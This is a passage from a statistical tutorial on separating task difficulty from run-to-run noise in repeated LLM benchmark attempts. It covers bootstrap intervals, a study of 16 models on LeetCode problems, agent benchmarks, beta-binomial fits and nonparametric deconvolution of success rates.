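The bootstrap gives an interval for each estimate by simulating the draw of a new benchmark. The analyst draws 200 tasks at random, with replacement, from the original 200, keeping each task's four attempts together, and applies the four steps to the new set. The analyst repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the invented data, the intervals are about 0.13 to 0.17 for the variance, 0.36 to 0.41 for the standard deviation and 0.53 to 0.68 for the intraclass correlation. These intervals apply to the population the tasks came from and are too wide if only the 200 tasks matter.

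Resampling the attempts within each task as well is a mistake, because it treats each observed rate as if it were the true rate. The resampled estimates then centre on 0.176, the variance of the observed rates, instead of 0.151. For the mean score, resampling both tasks and attempts does little harm. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, it widened intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%.

The subtraction can also give a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. Suppose every task has p = 0.5 and the numbers of tasks with zero to four successes are 10, 50, 82, 48 and 10. The observed rates have variance 0.056 and Ŵ/n is 0.065, so V̂ is −0.009. When the true spread is zero, about half of all samples give a negative estimate, because an unbiased estimator must sometimes fall below zero to average zero. For a single benchmark, an analyst can reasonably report the spread as zero, along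 with the upper end of the interval. An analyst who averages over many models or benchmarks should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would raise the average. An estimate far below zero relative to its sampling error suggests that attempts at the same task differ more than independent draws would.

Tasks have different numbers of attempts when runs crash or the design is uneven. If task i has n_i attempts and an observed success rate r_i, the analyst can average r_i(1−r_i)/(n_i−1) across tasks and subtract the result from the sample variance of the observed rates. This variance estimate remains unbiased if every task has at least two attempts and the evaluator fixed the numbers of attempts before seeing any results.

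Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the within-task variance by weighting each task by n_i − 1. This uses the data well when the number of attempts varies by chance, but it biases the estimate when the number depends on the task's difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5 and ten attempts each, and the other half have p = 1 and two attempts each. The within-task variance averaged across tasks is 0.125, but the weighted formula gives 0.225 on average.

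If the evaluator repeated only a random subset of the tasks, the analyst can estimate W from that subset and the mean μ from all tasks, then use V = μ(1−μ) − W.

### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues applied this estimator to 16 models. They took the 100 newest free problems on the programming-practice site LeetCode as of 22 March 2026, of which 18 were easy, 55 medium and 27 hard. They dropped one problem because five requests to GPT-4.1 returned nothing. Each model wrote Python solutions to each remaining problem five times under a detailed prompt and five times under a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 judged runs. A run counted as a success only if LeetCode's judge accepted the program. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it.

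The table gives results for seven of the models under the detailed prompt. The last three columns, computed from the published components, show the standard deviation that observed rates would have with one run and with five, and the standard deviation of the true rates.

| Model | Mean | Within-task variance | True spread (variance) | Intraclass correlation | SD, one run | SD, five runs | SD, true rates |
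|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.867 | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.341 | 0.291 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.840 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.65 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.812 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 0.392 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.596 | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 0.493 | 0.446 | 0.434 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.541 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.65 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.404 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.533 | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.83 | 0.501 | 0.466 | 0.457 |
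| Qwen-Turbo | 0.347 | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.467 |

Zhou and colleagues left two models with irregular settings out of their pooled figures. Among the other 14, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The estimates for individual models are uncertain because there were only 99 problems. The 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.71 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.68 to 0.86 for GPT-4.1. Under the minimal prompt the median was similar, at 0.77, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92 as its within-task variance halved.

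These correlations are high because most problems had either five successes or five failures. The share of such problems averaged 79.7% across the 16 models and ranged from 64.6% to 94.9%. These problems add nothing to the estimated within-task variance, so there is little noise to remove. For GPT-4.1, removing it lowers the standard deviation only from 0.446 to 0.434. With one run per problem, the standard deviation would be 0.493, a much larger overstatement that an analyst could not correct.

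With two or three runs, the estimated variance of the true success rates was close to the five-run estimate on the same problems. The average error was 0.0096 with two runs and 0.0054 with three. For GPT-4.1, an error of 0.0096 would change the standard deviation of the true rates by about 0.011. The variance estimate was never negative, even with two runs on half of the problems. The choice of problems affected the estimate more than the number of runs did, as the comparison between halves of the benchmark showed.

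Treating a model's 495 runs as independent makes the interval for performance on new problems too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4I), where I is the intraclass correlation. This factor is 1.99 at the median. Zhou and colleagues compared this interval with a bootstrap interval and measured a factor of 2.05. Unlimited runs on the same number of problems would narrow the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

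Zhou and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from these numbers. Their temperature is below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated sampling, and within-task variance depends directly on temperature. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have more noise. The problems are the newest ones, not a random sample from a defined population, and the study covers only single replies in Python, without tools. About 8% of runs hit a time or memory limit. In such cases the judge can rule differently on identical code, so some of the variation attributed to the model comes from the judge. Noise could also be underestimated if a provider returned a stored answer to repeated requests. The attempts would then agree and the correlation would be close to 1, but only Qwen-Turbo's correlation is that high.

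### Agents and higher temperatures

Comparable figures for agents are scarce because agent runs are expensive and public leaderboards rarely repeat them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks and found so few repeats of the same combination of model, task and supporting software that they couldn't separate run-to-run noise from effects specific to each combination.

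Some papers publish enough to calculate the components. V + W equals μ(1−μ), so only W has to be found, using the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. With three attempts, every mixed task adds exactly 1/3 in step 2. With four attempts it adds 1/4 or 1/3, and with five it adds 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the number of successes, so the share gives only a range for W.

Three sources allow this calculation. *CWE-bench*, the set of 250 software-security repairs, has four attempts per task. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the logic of running games, reports three attempts for three of its models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified and reports how often five attempts all succeed or all fail.

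| Source | Model | Mean | Within-task variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CWE-bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 0.642 | 0.044–0.058 | 0.75–0.81 |
| *CWE-bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.066–0.084 | 0.62–0.70 |
| *CWE-bench* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.576 | 0.092–0.115 | 0.53–0.62 |
| *GameLogicBench* | GLM-5.2 | 0.347 | 0.088 | 0.61 |
| *GameLogicBench* | Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.454 | 0.116 | 0.53 |
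| *GameLogicBench* | Kimi-K3 | 0.347 | 0.120 | 0.47 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2, temperature 0.2 | 0.635 | 0.054–0.081 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview, temperature 1.0 | 0.344 | 0.075–0.112 | 0.50–0.67 |

Most of these agents are noisier than the median model in the LeetCode study, whose within-task variance was 0.051. On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 passed or failed all five attempts on 73% of tasks, and DeepSWE-preview did so on 63%, compared with the LeetCode average of 79.7%. Subtracting sampling noise therefore matters more for these agents. With three attempts per task, it lowers the standard deviation of success rates from 0.383 to 0.326 for Kimi-K3, but would lower it only from 0.454 to 0.434 for GPT-4.1 on LeetCode.

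Results from other benchmarks are consistent with this but aren't detailed enough to calculate a correlation. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which sets agents tasks in scientific code, 28% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes over three attempts, which implies an average within-task variance of 0.093. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 25 banking tasks, between 11 and 19 tasks had mixed outcomes over eight attempts, depending on the model and setting. Mixed outcomes are more likely over eight attempts than over five, so these counts aren't directly comparable with the LeetCode figure.

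Agents are not always this noisy. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering-design tasks and found an intraclass correlation of 0.93. But it used graded scores rather than success and failure, so the mean does not determine the noise variance.

An agent can have a low intraclass correlation even when its results vary little between runs, if its true success rates are similar across tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions and call its single-run results essentially unreliable. They report 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest level. But the within-task variance implied by their figures is lower for GPT-4o (0.044) than for GPT-5 (0.054). GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the hardest questions, so its true success rates could not differ much between questions, and even modest noise was large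 by comparison. Reporting both the between-task and within-task variance helps readers avoid mistaking a low correlation for erratic behavior.

Temperature shifts variance between the components. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, and found that most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from noise in the answers at 0.8, with about the same total. For agents, a temperature of zero does not remove the noise. Across six combinations of model and agent software, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the benchmark score's standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at zero. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change one word, after which the agent's later steps diverge. Temperature can also change the true success rates. With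 one set of agent software, DeepSWE-preview's mean fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at zero, so an analyst can't use variance components estimated at one temperature for another.

The same caution applies to anything else held fixed across attempts, such as the prompt or an AI judge that scores the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated average rating, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated runs with a single judge would not show either effect. To measure such effects, Messing varies prompts, judges and temperatures in a small pilot and fits a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate variance for each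 source. With one fixed set-up and equal numbers of attempts per task, the standard way of fitting such a model gives the same V̂ as the four steps above with N − 1 in the first step, except that it returns zero when the subtraction would give a negative number.

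## Fitting a beta distribution to the counts

Many task distributions share the same mean and true spread. To get a full curve for G from a few attempts per task, an analyst has to assume something about its shape. The most common assumption is a beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with two positive parameters, α and β, and density

$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

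where the beta function B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1.

The mean is μ = α/(α+β) and the variance is μ(1−μ)/(α+β+1). Since the true spread and the within-task variance add up to μ(1−μ), the intraclass correlation is simply 1/(α+β+1). The ratio of the parameters therefore sets the mean, and their sum sets how much tasks differ. With a mean of 0.5, the family includes these curves:

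| α and β | Shape | SD of true rates | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | One hump around 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 1 | Flat | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Two peaks, at 0 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Nearly all tasks close to 0 or 1 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

If one parameter is below 1 and the other above it, the curve has a peak at one end only.

### From parameters to expected counts

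If true success rates follow a beta distribution and attempts are independent, the number of successes follows the *beta-binomial* distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\frac{B(\alpha+x,\;\beta+n-x)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The probability of a count comes from multiplying the binomial probability by the beta density and integrating over p. The powers of p combine, as do the powers of 1−p, and their integral is another beta function. This convenience is the main reason to use the beta family, since no theory of task difficulty implies that success rates follow a beta distribution.

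We can also build up the same probabilities one attempt at a time. The first attempt at a random task succeeds with probability α/(α+β). After one success, the task is more likely to be easy, so the second attempt succeeds with probability (α+1)/(α+β+1). After two successes, the third attempt succeeds with probability (α+2)/(α+β+2), and so on.

Matching moments means choosing the beta distribution with the estimated mean and true spread. The sum α+β must then equal Ŵ/V̂, the estimated within-task variance divided by the estimated true spread. In the invented data set this is 0.098/0.151 = 0.65. Multiplying by the mean success rate, 0.525, gives α = 0.34, and multiplying by the mean failure rate, 0.475, gives β = 0.31. The chance of four successes is then 0.525 × 0.813 × 0.883 × 0.915 = 0.345, or 69 tasks out of 200. The other counts fit just as closely:

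| Successes out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tasks | 60 | 24 | 20 | 28 | 68 |
| Expected under the fitted beta | 59 | 25 | 21 | 26 | 69 |

Matching the variance of the observed rates without subtracting the sampling noise gives α = 0.22 and β = 0.20. The resulting distribution predicts 68 tasks with no successes and 78 with four, because it counts the sampling noise twice. If V̂ is zero or negative, no beta distribution matches it, and the best option is to give every task the same rate.

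Maximum likelihood instead chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over an earlier method that sorted observed rates into bins and fitted a beta to the bins. In a simulation of 10,000 problems with evenly spread true rates and 100 attempts each, the binned fit put far too much weight near zero, while the beta-binomial fit was close to flat. Maximum likelihood also handles unequal numbers of attempts, since each task enters the formula with its own n. For the invented data it gives α = 0.343 and β = 0.313, with standard errors of about 0.06 and 0.05, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

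### What a good fit leaves open

A chi-squared test of the fitted counts gives a p-value of 0.83, so the data offer no reason to reject the beta distribution. But the test only compares five shares, which depend on nothing beyond the first four moments of G. Other distributions with those moments fit exactly as well:

- About 24% of tasks are impossible, 32% have a true rate of 0.35 and 44% have a true rate of 0.94.
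- About 39% of tasks have a true rate of 0.07, 32% have a true rate of 0.66 and 28% always succeed.

The first population contains 48 impossible tasks per 200, and the second contains none. Under the fitted beta distribution, no task is strictly impossible, though 19% have true rates below 5%.

More attempts per task reduce the range of distributions that fit the counts, but more than one still fits. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that a flat distribution and one concentrated on a finite set of rates produce identical counts even at 64 attempts per task. A good fit at four attempts supports statements about up to four attempts, such as the chance that three in a row succeed. Any statement about how many tasks the model can never solve depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

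### Beta fits in the coding study

Zhou and colleagues used moment matching to fit a beta distribution to each of 16 models' results on 99 LeetCode problems. The fitted α ranged from 0.01 to 0.56 and β from 0.03 to 0.24. Because all the parameters are below 1, every fitted curve has two peaks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, α was 0.10 and β was 0.09, which puts most problems' success rates very close to 0 or 1.

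Parameters this small are sensitive to the estimated variance. At Qwen-Turbo's mean of 0.347, a true variance of 0.2155 implies α+β = 0.051, and a true variance of 0.2178, only 1% larger, implies 0.040.

To test the fits, Zhou and colleagues made 50 random splits of the problems into halves for each model. They fitted the beta on one half and used it to predict the share of problems in the other half that the model would pass on all five runs, and the share it would pass at least once in three. These shares depend on the third to fifth moments, but the fit uses only the first two, so the predictions rely on the assumed beta shape for the higher moments.

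Averaged over the 50 splits, the predictions were off by 1.6 percentage points for five passes out of five and by 1.0 for at least one pass out of three. The predictions therefore had little systematic bias, but averaging makes the test easy because every problem helps to fit the curve in about half of the splits. On a single split, the typical error for five passes out of five was 7.9 points. Using the share observed in the first half as the prediction gave a typical error of 7.7 points.

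Most of the single-split error came from differences in average difficulty between the halves. In a related test on 14 of the models, Zhou and colleagues kept α+β from one half but used the other half's mean score, which cut the error from 7.5 points to 3.6. The two-parameter fit thus adds little when an evaluator has already observed the quantity of interest, and is more useful for unobserved quantities, including success over many attempts.

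### Wang's one-parameter rule

Wang proposes a simpler distribution, beta(p, 1−p), where p is the model's mean accuracy rather than its success rate on one task. In the notation used here, α = μ and β = 1−μ, so a model with 70% accuracy would have α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. The parameters always sum to 1, which makes the intraclass correlation 1/(1+1) = 0.5 at every accuracy, so half of the variance of a single attempt comes from differences between tasks and half from luck.

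Two kinds of evidence support the rule. Wang grouped models by accuracy, pooled the answers within each group, and found that beta curves closely fitted the resulting question-level success rates. However, the fitted α+β tended to fall as accuracy rose, and the curves for very weak models usually had a single peak. Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question was usually close to μ(1−μ), as the rule predicts.

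Neither result measures the intraclass correlation of a single model. For two models with the same mean and one answer each, the variance of the difference is 2μ(1−μ) minus twice the covariance of their true success rates across questions. If that variance equals μ(1−μ), the covariance is half of μ(1−μ). If the two models have identical true rates on every question, the covariance equals the variance of those rates, and the correlation is 0.5. If their rates differ, the average of the two models' true-rate variances must exceed the covariance, so their average correlation is above 0.5. Pooling models has a similar effect, because averaging evens out differences between them. Where the rule fits Wang's data, it therefore gives a lower bound on the typical model's correlation.

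The coding study's median correlation of 0.74 is well above this floor. For a model with a mean of 0.6, the rule predicts that five runs will all pass or all fail on 51% of problems, but the study's average was 79.7%.

Zhou and colleagues point to their low temperature and to the benchmark's problems being mostly either easy or hard. Wang's CRUXEval results fit the first explanation, since a lower temperature reduced the variance from luck and increased the variance between questions, leaving the total about the same. This is what happens if each model becomes more consistent while the covariance between models stays the same. But temperature can't explain everything, because correlations in the coding study varied widely among models that nearly all ran at the same temperature.

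At a given mean, a high correlation means that few problems have true rates in the middle, so polarisation partly restates the result. It also depends on both the model and the benchmark. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergencies, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs on the same 73 tasks. Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and Gemini on 42.5%, where the rule predicts 40% to 41%.

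Correlations in other studies fall on both sides of 0.5. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 for four combinations of model and agent software, based on 147,002 runs of coding agents. Mustahsan and colleagues report correlations as low as 0.30 on GAIA, but 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding facts across several documents. On the 107 operations-research tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 at least once in three runs and 14 every time, which implies a correlation between 0.43 and 0.54. Separating the effect of temperature from that of the problems would require repeated runs on the same problems at several temperatures, which the coding study did not include.

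The rule is a reasonable first guess when an evaluator has only one attempt per task. With two or more, it is better to estimate α+β. On the invented data, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.35 for the true rates, compared with the estimate of 0.39. It also predicts 50 tasks with no successes, but there were 60.

### Where the beta shape fails

A beta distribution can't have peaks at both ends and another in the middle. Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible, 30% are trivial and 40% have a true success rate of 0.5. The beta with the same mean and variance has α = β = 0.33 and puts fewer than 5% of tasks between 0.45 and 0.55. With 200 tasks and four attempts each, the expected numbers of tasks with zero to four successes are 65, 20, 30, 20 and 65, compared with 64, 25, 22, 25 and 64 under the beta. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time.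 The beta fit still estimates the variance correctly, but it badly misrepresents how the success rates are distributed.

Real benchmarks contain such groups. Singh and Singh examined public records of 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama 3 models. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, 87 of 140 problems had no successes. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, one of 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. A smooth curve cannot represent one isolated hard problem. Under one treatment of the observed rates, the beta-binomial forecast understated the remaining failures at 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 85.

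Guessing causes a different problem on multiple-choice tests. If a model always answers half of the questions correctly and guesses among four options on the rest, half of the questions have p = 1 and half have p = 0.25. The matching beta puts a quarter of the questions below 0.25, where there are none. If the model guesses on every question, the true spread is zero, but Wang's rule gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Wang notes this exception on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for models that score near chance. An analyst can rescale the beta to run from the guessing rate to 1. But p can still fall below the guessing rate, because a model that reliably picks a wrong option on a question will score close to 0 on it.

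Wrong answer keys distort the fit most for strong models. Suppose a model gives the right answer 99% of the time, but the key is wrong on 3% of questions, where the model always scores 0. To account for those questions, the fitted beta needs a thin tail extending from 1 down to 0. With 200 questions and four attempts at each, this beta predicts about four questions with one or two successes, while the true expected number is 0.1.

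### Adding point masses at 0 and 1

The usual repair gives impossible and certain tasks their own shares, w₀ and w₁, and lets a beta distribution describe the rest. The expected share of tasks with no successes becomes

$$w_0 + (1-w_0-w_1)\,P_{\text{beta-binomial}}(0).$$

The share of tasks with n successes is w₁ plus the beta-binomial probability of n successes multiplied by 1−w₀−w₁. For counts between 0 and n, the share is just the beta-binomial probability multiplied by 1−w₀−w₁. Wang suggests the mass at 0 for questions that every model fails. A fitted α that keeps falling as attempts are added is a sign that this mass is needed, because an ordinary beta distribution can approximate a group of impossible tasks only as α approaches 0.

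The repaired model has four parameters, and four attempts per task yield only four independent shares, so testing the model requires at least five attempts per task. Even then, the estimated split between impossible tasks and hard but possible ones depends on the shape assumed for the rest of the distribution. In the invented data, adding point masses to the beta raises the log-likelihood by a negligible 0.2 at most, but the first of the two alternative populations above, in which 24% of tasks are impossible, fits equally well.

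Outside information about each task can help separate zeros due to a point mass from zeros due to the beta. In simulations, *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021) did this much better than random guessing, but its model had a separate explanatory variable for each source of zeros and prior information about how common the extra zeros were. For a benchmark, one such variable might be the time a human expert needs for the task.

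Another option is a mixture of several betas. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* allows up to four and chooses the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A single beta scored best in 95% of fits. That is weak evidence for the beta shape, because 100 of the 104 combinations of model and benchmark had 53 tasks or fewer. With so few tasks, a second beta has to raise the log-likelihood by five or six units to offset the penalty for its three extra parameters. The other four combinations had 3,600 science questions each, and with five attempts per question a single beta scored best every time.

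## Estimating the distribution without assuming its shape

Even a mixture of several betas assumes a particular shape for each part of the task distribution. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood* avoids assuming a shape by searching all distributions on the range from 0 to 1, smooth or spiky, for one that makes the observed counts most probable.

### A grid, a matrix and a list of weights

A computer can't try every distribution, so the analyst replaces the range from 0 to 1 with a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Each grid value p_j gets an unknown weight w_j, which is the share of tasks with that true rate. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The analyst then fills a matrix with binomial probabilities,

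$$A_{xj} = \binom{n}{x} p_j^{\,x}(1-p_j)^{n-x}.$$

With four attempts and 101 grid values, the matrix has 5 rows and 101 columns. The column for p = 0.5, for example, holds 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the predicted share of tasks with each number of successes, f_x = Σ_j A_xj w_j. If N_x tasks had x successes, the best weights maximise Σ_x N_x log f_x.

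*Expectation-maximisation* is the simplest way to find them. The analyst starts with equal weights, treats them as a prior, and uses Bayes' rule to work out for each task how probable each grid value is given its count. The average of these posterior distributions over all tasks becomes the new set of weights, and the procedure repeats. With s_x for the observed share of tasks with x successes, one step is

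$$w_j^{\text{new}} = w_j \sum_{x=0}^{n} \frac{s_x}{f_x}\,A_{xj}.$$

In *Regularized-Likelihood Deconvolution with Posterior-Density Reconstruction*, Di Marzio, Fensore and colleagues (2026) use a single step of this kind to correct a simpler first estimate. They explain that repeating the step keeps raising the likelihood and leads to the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate.

With equal weights, about a fifth of the tasks in the invented data set should have each count, but the observed shares are 30%, 12%, 10%, 14% and 34%. A task with p = 0 can only produce a count of zero, so the first step multiplies its weight by about 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The same step multiplies the weight at p = 1 by 1.7 and the weight at p = 0.5 by 0.71, which shifts weight towards the ends.

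Later steps correct the finer details slowly. If true rates are spread evenly, each step removes about 29% of the remaining error in the second polynomial component of G, but only 0.8% in the fourth. These fractions also measure how much information four attempts give about each component. After 20 steps, about 85% of the original error in the fourth component remains, so an analyst who stops there gets a smooth curve, but much of its detail comes from the starting weights.

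The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum of the log-likelihood that is lower than the global one. This makes faster methods possible. Koenker (2024) writes in *Bayesian Deconvolution* that interior-point methods, a standard tool for convex problems, are considerably more efficient than expectation-maximisation. If tasks have different numbers of attempts, the matrix has one row per task instead of one per count, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

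The more attempts per task, the finer the grid has to be. Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that near p = 0, the chance of at least one success in n attempts rises n times as fast as p. Moving from p = 0 to 0.01 raises that chance from 0 to 4% with four attempts, but from 0 to 63% with 100. A spacing of 0.01 is fine for four attempts but much too coarse near 0 and 1 for 100.

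### Why the answer is often a few spikes

The factor that multiplies each weight in expectation-maximisation also explains what the best distribution looks like. As a function of p, it is

$$M(p) = \sum_{x=0}^{n} \frac{s_x}{f_x}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

At the maximum of the likelihood, M(p) is at most 1 for every p, because moving a little weight to a value of p where M(p) exceeded 1 would make the counts more probable. M(p) equals 1 wherever the distribution has weight. After the fit, the ratios s_x/f_x are constants, so M is a polynomial in p of degree at most n.

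If some distribution reproduces the observed shares exactly, every ratio is 1, and M(p) is 1 for every p because binomial probabilities add up to 1. M(p) then doesn't rule out any value of p, and many distributions, including smooth ones, can reach the same maximum.

If no distribution reproduces the observed shares, M is not constant. A polynomial of degree four that never exceeds 1 can equal 1 at most at two values strictly between 0 and 1, or at 0, 1 and one value between them. The best distribution must put all its weight on those values, so it has at most three spikes. In this case it is also unique.

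Vinayak and colleagues note that mixtures of binomials can produce only a small part of all the sets of shares that add up to 1, and that the observed set very often lies outside that part. Maximum likelihood then returns the closest set that a mixture can produce, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. The researchers also note that the fitted shares are always unique, even when the distribution behind them is not.

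In the data set with a negative variance estimate, 10, 50, 82, 48 and 10 of the 200 tasks had zero, one, two, three and four successes. No mixture of binomials gives two successes a probability as high as the observed 41%. Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates that every task has a true rate of 0.4975, the overall mean, which predicts counts of 13, 50, 75, 50 and 12. With only 200 tasks, chance could easily produce the difference between the observed and predicted counts. A difference too large for chance would cast doubt on the noise model, as a strongly negative variance estimate does.

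More attempts per task add more moments that must be consistent with one another, so the observed shares fall outside the possible set more often. An analyst with many attempts per task will therefore usually get a few sharp spikes even if the true distribution is smooth, so the spikes aren't evidence that the benchmark contains that many kinds of task. There are at most as many spikes as observations, and in practice the number is closer to the logarithm of the number of observations, according to Koenker.

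### Exact fits that disagree

The invented data set lies inside the possible set, so many distributions reproduce all five observed shares exactly. One has four spikes, with 21.2% of tasks at p = 0, 26.7% at 0.243, 31.7% at 0.808 and 20.4% at 1. Under this distribution, the model would have no chance of solving about 42 of the 60 tasks without a success. Almost all of the other 18 would be tasks with a true rate of 0.243 that the model failed every time by chance.

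A distribution with only three spikes can also fit the data exactly. Like the three-group populations that fitted as well as the beta, these solutions differ in the share of tasks they place at each end. One has 23.8% of tasks at p = 0 and none at 1, and another has none at 0 and 25.8% at 1. Smooth distributions can fit exactly too. If expectation-maximisation starts from the fitted beta distribution instead of equal weights, the first step changes the density by no more than 2.5% anywhere, and further steps lead to an exact fit that still has weight at every grid value. Software may return any of these distributions, depending on the algorithm and starting point, and they predict different gains from further retries.

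The analyst can find out how far exact fits can disagree by *linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To bound the share of impossible tasks, for example, the analyst requires the weights to reproduce the five observed shares and then maximises the weight at p = 0. The calculation uses the same grid and matrix as maximum likelihood. For the invented data, the results are:

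| Quantity | Fitted beta | Four spikes | Range over all exact fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true rates | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Share with p of at least 0.5 | 52% | 52% | 42–65% |
| Share with p of at most 0.05 | 19% | 21% | 0–35% |
| Share with p = 0 | 0% | 21% | 0–24% |
| Share with p = 1 | 0% | 20% | 0–26% |

The ranges in the last column ignore sampling error. The standard deviation has no range because four attempts per task are enough to identify it. The upper limit on the share of impossible tasks is 24%, lower than the 30% of tasks that had no successes, because tasks solved once in four attempts have true success rates above zero, and similar tasks must sometimes fail all four times. So at least about 12 of the 60 unsolved tasks are probably possible.

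### Efron's smooth alternative

Efron keeps the grid and the binomial matrix but doesn't let the weights vary freely. The logarithm of the weights has to follow a smooth curve with a few adjustable coefficients:

$$w_j(a) = \frac{\exp(Q_j \cdot a)}{\sum_i \exp(Q_i \cdot a)}.$$

Here a is the list of coefficients and Q_j contains the values of a few fixed curves at p_j. The usual choice is a natural spline, made of cubic curves joined smoothly and continued as straight lines at the ends. The exponential keeps the weights positive, and the denominator makes them add up to 1.

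A beta distribution has the same form, because its log density is a constant plus multiples of log p and log(1 − p). Efron's method replaces these two curves with a larger and more flexible set. Narasimhan and Efron's R package *deconvolveR* carries out the fit.

The coefficients maximise a penalised log-likelihood,

$$\sum_x N_x \log f_x(a) - c_0 \lVert a \rVert,$$

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If all coefficients are zero, the weights are equal, so the penalty pulls the estimate towards a flat distribution. The constant c₀ sets the strength of the pull.

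Standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that small changes in the coefficients make the data much less probable, so the data determine the coefficients well. Write I for the Fisher information, which measures this curvature, and ṡ and s̈ for the first and second derivatives of the penalty. The approximate covariance and bias of the estimated coefficients are

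$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a) \approx (I+\ddot s)^{-1} I\,(I+\ddot s)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Bias}(\hat a) \approx -(I+\ddot s)^{-1}\dot s.$$

The slopes of the weights with respect to the coefficients then convert these into a standard error and a bias for each weight. This bias includes only the effect of the penalty, not the error from having no curve in the family that matches the true distribution.

The analyst has to make three choices, and for benchmarks the usual defaults need some thought.

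The first is the range of the grid. A grid from 0.01 to 0.99 treats every impossible task as one with a 1% success rate. With four attempts per task this hardly affects the fit, since a task with p = 0.01 fails all four 96% of the time. But the estimate then can't show whether any tasks are impossible. To represent a group of impossible tasks, the analyst has to add 0 and 1 to the grid and give each a separate coefficient, because a smooth curve can't give one grid value much more weight than its neighbours.

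*deconvolveR* uses five coefficients by default. If every task has four attempts, the likelihood can't determine all five, so the penalty determines the rest. Using fewer coefficients than attempts is better, and it also leaves degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

The penalty's default strength is c₀ = 1. The ratio of the total curvature of the penalty to that of the log-likelihood is a useful check, because it compares the information added by the penalty with the information in the data. In one of the package's examples, with two separate humps and five coefficients, the ratio was 0.3% at c₀ = 1 and 48% at c₀ = 32. Strong penalties are risky for benchmarks with many very easy and very hard tasks, because they pull the estimated distribution towards a flat one. A flat distribution has a standard deviation of 0.29, so this pull would reduce the estimate of 0.39 for the invented data.

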